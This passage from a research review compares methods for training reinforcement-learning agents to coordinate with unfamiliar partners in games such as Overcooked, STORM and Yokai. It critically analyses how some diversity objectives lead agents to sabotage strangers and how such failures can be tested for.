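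Defenders of this view can argue that realistic partners matter more than the worst possible one. Suppose that in a single round, 90% of people pull left. An ego agent that prepares for people will pull left and average 0.9 points, while one that prepares for the worst case will choose at random and average 0.5. Simmons and colleagues add that rewards designed to force diversity make agents play in artificial ways instead of capturing how people differ.

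The answer is convincing if the designer knows which partners are realistic. Sriraman and colleagues treat every convention as equally likely, while Simmons and colleagues derive their partners from reaction times and perception. Even the partners from Simmons and colleagues vary less than people do. The standard deviation of how long players held the main engine on was 171 milliseconds among people and 49 milliseconds among the simulated partners.

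Studies with people show how well an agent does with typical partners but are too small to show much about rare ones. If one person in a hundred follows a convention that the agent can't handle, a study with 40 people has a two-in-three chance of including no such person. In Overcooked, this gap would reduce the average number of soups by at most 1%. Hayler and colleagues give self-driving cars from different companies as another example of agents that must coordinate without preparation. For those cars, failing in one encounter out of a hundred would be unacceptable.

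## What direct comparisons show and where they conflict

Most of the evidence for each remedy comes from the people who proposed it. Two of these teams also tested CoMeDi, which hides a partner's identity by switching partners partway through a game. Lauffer and colleagues found that its agents sabotaged their partners, but Wang and colleagues found it the strongest of the six methods they compared with their own, ROTATE. ROTATE keeps generating teammates that raise the ego agent's regret, but trains them to stay competent in every state they reach.

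### What a low cross-play score shows

Designers of partner populations often treat a low cross-play score as a sign that teams follow different conventions. Lauffer and colleagues used the Cramped Room kitchen to examine three methods that reward low cross-play. AD-RPG is adversarial diversity with the added requirement that every agent be a best response to some partner.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
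|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| AD-RPG | 240 | 240 |

Each soup earns 20 points, so CoMeDi's mixed teams served about one soup every ten games. The low scores for CoMeDi and adversarial diversity don't show that their teams learned different conventions. Lauffer and colleagues watched the games and saw agents from both methods stand in front of the plate dispenser whenever their partner came from another team, which stops every delivery whatever routine the partner follows. Judged by scores alone, these two methods would seem to have produced completely incompatible teams, and AD-RPG would seem to have produced no diversity at all.

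The objective itself gives the wrong population a higher score. With Lauffer and colleagues' cross-play weight of 0.25, each team from plain adversarial diversity scores 240 − 0.25 × 1.25, or about 239.7, while each AD-RPG team scores only 240 − 0.25 × 240, or 180.

Lauffer and colleagues conclude that Cramped Room has very little real diversity, and that agents score badly together there only if they have an incentive to sabotage. The second claim is too strong. In their own attack on a self-play agent, a cook who circled clockwise and one who circled anticlockwise scored 4.6 together, even though the attacker's policy was sensible. The kitchen therefore has at least two conventions that clash when neither cook gives way. High cross-play scores are as ambiguous as low ones, since AD-RPG's 240 could mean that both of its teams circle in the same direction or that they learned to step aside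 for each other.

STORM, where two agents score by collecting coins of the same colour, allows a clearer test. A mixed team can score 0 because its members prefer different colours or because one of them refuses to collect any coins. CoMeDi quickly drove cross-play scores to 0 in this game. Agents in AD-RPG's mixed teams also preferred different colours, but the teams still scored above 0, so a good self-play score did not require a cross-play score of 0.

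The variant with the penalty corner makes sabotage easier to see, because no colour preference gives an agent a reason to stand in that corner and a clash of colours can't push the score below 0. Lauffer and colleagues found that CoMeDi's agents still learned to enter the corner in cross-play and received a large negative score, while AD-RPG's agents stayed away.

Like the unplayable cards that Cui and colleagues counted in Hanabi, the corner gives agents a harmful option that no useful convention needs. Such a test can reveal sabotage but can't rule it out, because an agent that stays out of the corner might still refuse to pick up coins.

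### Two verdicts on CoMeDi

Both teams used Cramped Room, so the choice of game does not explain the disagreement. CoMeDi's agents had blocked the plates in that kitchen. But when Wang and colleagues trained an ego agent there with CoMeDi partners, it averaged 145.2 points with unfamiliar partners, more than agents trained with any other method except their own ROTATE.

A more important difference is what they measured. Lauffer and colleagues looked at how the members of a CoMeDi population treat each other. Wang and colleagues used a population of ten to train a separate agent, called the ego agent, then tested it with partners from outside the population. An ego agent can still learn something from saboteurs. If a cook blocks the plates only after a wrong first move, the ego agent can deliver soup in the games where it makes the right one by chance. The first member of a CoMeDi population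 also comes from ordinary self-play, so it has no incentive to sabotage anyone. An ego agent could therefore learn a good deal from a population in which most members sabotage strangers, though probably less than it would without the sabotage.

CoMeDi is the best rival method on average, but its results also vary widely between tasks. Among the six rivals, it came first in Level-Based Foraging and three kitchens, third in Counter Circuit, and last in Asymmetric Advantages.

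The test partners may have helped CoMeDi. Its high average in Cramped Room came from partners trained with BRDiv, which also rewards high self-play and low cross-play scores, so an agent trained with CoMeDi's population had probably met similar behaviour before. With its least suitable partner there, the agent earned 27% of the best return anyone had achieved with that partner, and two of the other rivals did at least as well.

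The amount of sabotage also depends on CoMeDi's two weights: α, which rewards low cross-play, and β, which rewards good play after the switch of partners. Wang and colleagues tuned both by hand and then tried 15 random configurations for each task. Lauffer and colleagues don't report their CoMeDi weights, so their agents may have had too little incentive to cooperate after the switch.

Tuning does not necessarily solve this problem, because weights that produce a good ego agent may still leave an incentive to sabotage. In the five-round lever game, jamming the machine after a mismatch adds 4α to CoMeDi's objective and subtracts 6β, so it raises the objective whenever α is more than 1.5 times β. Wang and colleagues settled on α = 0.4 and β = 0.7 for Cramped Room, and on α = 0.7 and β = 0.4 for Coordination Ring. In the lever game, jamming would lower the objective with the first pair of weights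 and raise it with the second. The kitchens have different payoffs, so this doesn't show that their agents sabotaged anyone.

The two teams may have tested different versions of CoMeDi. In the original, either policy can control either player before the switch, but in the version Wang and colleagues describe, the new teammate always controls its own player and only the partner's actions alternate between two policies.

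Lauffer and colleagues' results are enough to reject the claim that CoMeDi reliably prevents sabotage. Wang and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because an ego agent can be good even if the population contains saboteurs. Wang and colleagues' results also don't show that hiding the partner's identity made CoMeDi successful, since they didn't test a version of CoMeDi without mixed-play. CoMeDi's own study with people did include such a version, and mixed-play improved the scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that CoMeDi did well because mixed-play resembles their own objective, which also rewards teammates for cooperating after a switch of partners. This seems plausible but is still a conjecture.

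Neither team ran ADVERSITY, which hides the partner more thoroughly, so it is also unclear how well that method works. Lauffer and colleagues base their case against it on a small matrix game. A more decisive test of CoMeDi would be to record which members of a population sabotage strangers, then train one ego agent with the whole population and another without those members.

### ROTATE against six other methods

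Wang and colleagues ran the broader comparison of methods for training agents to work with strangers. They used the five standard Overcooked kitchens and a version of Level-Based Foraging in which both agents must load each apple together. They gave every method except fictitious co-play the same total number of game steps, between 240 and 440 million depending on the task. For fictitious co-play, they instead trained about 110 partners, a population similar in size to the original.

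The trained ego agents then played with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners per task. Some partners came from self-play or BRDiv, and others were simple programs, such as a cook that only puts onions in pots. Each ego agent played 64 games with every partner, and the researchers repeated the training six times.

| Training method | Foraging (% of apples) | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
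|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 89.5 | 175.1 | 251.7 | 83.2 | 115.5 | 107.0 |
| CoMeDi | 85.8 | 145.2 | 168.3 | 71.7 | 111.6 | 103.5 |
| COLE | 82.5 | 127.1 | 172.7 | 50.0 | 101.6 | 77.7 |
| Fictitious co-play | 77.9 | 129.0 | 181.6 | 72.1 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| BRDiv | 77.2 | 100.3 | 175.0 | 44.8 | 66.8 | 87.2 |
| PAIRED | 63.8 | 85.8 | 186.2 | 75.3 | 101.6 | 50.5 |
| Minimax return | 19.0 | 107.9 | 258.6 | 64.6 | 77.9 | 36.3 |

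ROTATE came first on five of the six tasks, but its lead varied. In Cramped Room it beat CoMeDi by 30 points, or one and a half soups per game. In Forced Coordination the difference was 3.5 points, about one soup every six games.

Wang and colleagues also estimated how often a random ROTATE run would beat a random run of another method when both are paired with a randomly chosen test partner. They could not rule out a 50% chance against CoMeDi in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, or against PAIRED in Counter Circuit. Their error ranges account for differences between training runs but treat the test partners as fixed. A different set of test partners could therefore change the closer results, even if every training run came out the same.

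The minimax method uses the same training loop as ROTATE but trains each new teammate to minimise the ego agent's return. It ranked first in Asymmetric Advantages and last in both Level-Based Foraging and Forced Coordination. Each cook in Asymmetric Advantages can work alone, and Wang and colleagues saw from watching the trained agents that the adversary could not reduce the score to zero or prevent the ego agent from learning to cook by itself. In the other two tasks, an adversary can refuse to load an apple or pass an onion, and the ego agent then learns almost nothing.

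In Asymmetric Advantages, two cooks who divide the work well can still beat one cooking alone, because one starts closer to the onions and the other closer to the delivery point. The minimax agent did especially well with the simple programs and the somewhat adversarial BRDiv partners, but less well with the more cooperative self-play agents. Its overall win depends partly on how many partners of each type the researchers included.

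An average can hide a complete failure with one partner, so Wang and colleagues also report each agent's score with its worst partner. This score is the agent's return divided by the highest return any agent had achieved with that partner. ROTATE had the highest worst-partner score on the same five tasks and the second highest in Asymmetric Advantages. Even so, its score was only 34% in Cramped Room and 39% in Counter Circuit.

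ROTATE's lead over the other methods shrinks further when the partner is a model of human play. It had the highest average only in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, though no other method was significantly better in any kitchen. Its main advantage was consistency. In every kitchen, ROTATE earned between 61% and 87% of what the human model scored with a copy of itself, while CoMeDi fell to 43% in Asymmetric Advantages and the minimax agent to 25% in Forced Coordination. This is weaker evidence than the 40-person study of GOAT, because a model of recorded games can't show how people would adjust to an agent they had just met.

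### Cross-play grids and the missing comparison

Lauffer and colleagues tested cooperation with strangers differently. They trained ten agents by self-play, half with a small bonus for random behaviour and half with a larger one. They added ten agents from adversarial diversity and ten from AD-RPG, then paired every agent with every other one in both roles. Each of the 900 cells in the resulting grid is the average of 1,000 games.

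In Cramped Room and Forced Coordination, the self-play agents often cooperated well within their own group but scored close to zero with agents from other groups. In Forced Coordination, AD-RPG agents did almost perfectly with any partner when playing the cook who receives the onions. They could pick up onions wherever the partner left them, whereas agents trained with the other methods could handle only one way of passing them.

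This result also implies that the partners from adversarial diversity kept cooperating with AD-RPG's agents, because no agent on the other side could have made soup if these partners had refused to pass onions. Yet similar training had taught agents to block the plates in Cramped Room. An adversarial objective creates an incentive for sabotage, but the agents it produces don't necessarily sabotage every unfamiliar partner.

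In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, which allow more ways of working together, the self-play agents had very low cross-play scores. AD-RPG scored much higher when agents from its own runs played together, and its scores were rarely close to zero.

However, agents can score well within their own group either because they adapt to each other or because they all play alike, and the group's average score doesn't distinguish the two. In Hanabi with three or four colours, the self-play agents with the larger randomness bonus played significantly better with each other than those with the smaller one. Lauffer and colleagues suspect that the larger bonus led them all to similar strategies. The results with agents trained by other methods are better evidence of adaptation.

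Neither team compared rational policy gradient, the method behind AD-RPG, with ROTATE, although each paper discusses the other. Their published scores aren't directly comparable. AD-RPG's 240 in Cramped Room comes from agents that trained in the same population, while ROTATE's 175.1 comes from games with nine outside partners. Even the best teammates known for those nine averaged only about 220. ROTATE's ego agent also has a memory of the game so far, which AD-RPG's policies lack.

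The methods that both teams tested don't provide a common standard either. PAIRED's agent failed to learn the task properly in the STORM experiments, but PAIRED came second in Wang and colleagues' Counter Circuit tests. A fair comparison between AD-RPG and ROTATE would need the same games, test partners, memory and amount of training.

### Who counts as a test partner

Wang and colleagues test agents only with competent partners, meaning partners with whom some agent could earn a reasonable return. This follows the usual definition of ad hoc teamwork and avoids penalising an agent for a partner that ruins every game. However, the results provide little evidence about how agents cope with partners who don't know the task or stop helping.

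Competence is hard to separate from compatibility. The researchers adjusted BRDiv's settings to avoid partners that scored well with their own teammate but close to zero with everyone else, because they considered such partners too adversarial. A cook who blocks strangers fits that description, but so does a player who pulls the right lever when everyone else pulls the left. Excluding such partners removes saboteurs from the test, but it may also remove honest partners whose convention is unusually hard to work with.

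They also dropped candidates whose cross-play scores indicated that they added no diversity. Those scores help avoid a test set full of near-identical partners, but they can't show whether two partners follow different conventions or one has learned to obstruct the other.

Most of the games are small, with two players who both see the whole grid. Lauffer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that successful play in Overcooked requires only trivial levels of coordination. Wang and colleagues tried two harder versions of Level-Based Foraging. In the first, agents could see only two squares in each direction. A simple extension of ROTATE with memory scored 0.75 to CoMeDi's 0.70, and a version that also learned to estimate the hidden parts of the grid reached 0.89. In the second, two ego agents joined two unfamiliar teammates, and ROTATE scored 0.887 to CoMeDi's 0.672. These results suggest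 that ROTATE's advantage isn't limited to pairs with a full view, but they come from one game and compare ROTATE with only one other method.

### When someone else writes the code

Researchers usually test zero-shot coordination by training the same program several times with different random seeds. But independent teams would write different programs from the same description, and small choices in the code might lead to incompatible agents.

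Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* using other-play, which shuffles the labels of interchangeable actions. Their test game was Yokai, a recent alternative to Hanabi for testing coordination. They trained 22 versions of the program with eight seeds each, varying details such as the type of neural network, the number of layers and how the learning rate changes over time. They then discarded 11 versions whose teams played too poorly even with themselves.

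Agents from the same remaining version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. So for other-play in this game, testing with different seeds was a good substitute for testing with different implementations.

The result may not apply to methods that reward incompatibility. Other-play tries to remove arbitrary conventions, whereas CoMeDi and adversarial diversity train partners to play badly together. A small change to their weights could determine whether agents learn a new routine or block the plates. One research group also wrote all 22 versions, so the test did not include misunderstandings that can arise when other groups implement a method from a paper. Wolski and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one game, one coordination method and one underlying learning algorithm.

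Their experiment also shows why results from only a few seeds can mislead. In one version, three of the eight training runs produced noticeably weaker agents. At least one of those runs appears in 18 of the 28 possible pairs, so a few bad runs can make an implementation look incompatible. Lauffer and colleagues trained five seeds per method for their grids, and Wang and colleagues used six for their main comparison.

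### Searching for coordination failures

Average scores can miss failures that occur only in rare situations. Training an attacker, as Lauffer and colleagues did in STORM, can find these failures but requires a new training run for every agent tested. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) instead searches for difficult starting positions.

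The DisQ method works with agents that estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring. Agents that share a reward should estimate roughly the same total from the same position. If one estimates 100 points and the other 20, at least one estimate is wrong. DisQ compares each agent's highest estimate at the start of a game and runs the game only if the difference exceeds a threshold. Checking the estimates requires no simulation, so a tester can examine many starting positions with little computation.

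Gross and colleagues tested DisQ in four environments. In most configurations, it found more failures than choosing starting positions at random or searching for them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes and recombines the most promising test cases. They counted a game as a failure if its total reward fell below a threshold based on the team's usual results. They acknowledge that a low reward can't show whether the agents made incompatible choices or one of them played badly.

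DisQ does not directly apply to the agents studied by Lauffer and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, because those agents' learning algorithms don't estimate the value of each action separately. It could also miss the simplest failure between strangers. In the lever game, an agent that pulls left and an agent that pulls right each expect 1 point from their own choice, so their highest estimates match even though they score 0 together.

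A saboteur that uses a handshake would be hard to find for a similar reason. At the start of the game, it can't yet distinguish a stranger from its usual partner, so both agents' score estimates may be high. The estimates would diverge only after the handshake failed. The saboteur's would then be low because it was going to ruin the game, while its partner's would still be based on finishing the soup. Checking the estimates throughout the game might detect this difference. Gross and colleagues mention this extension but point out that it would require running the games, which DisQ is meant to avoid.
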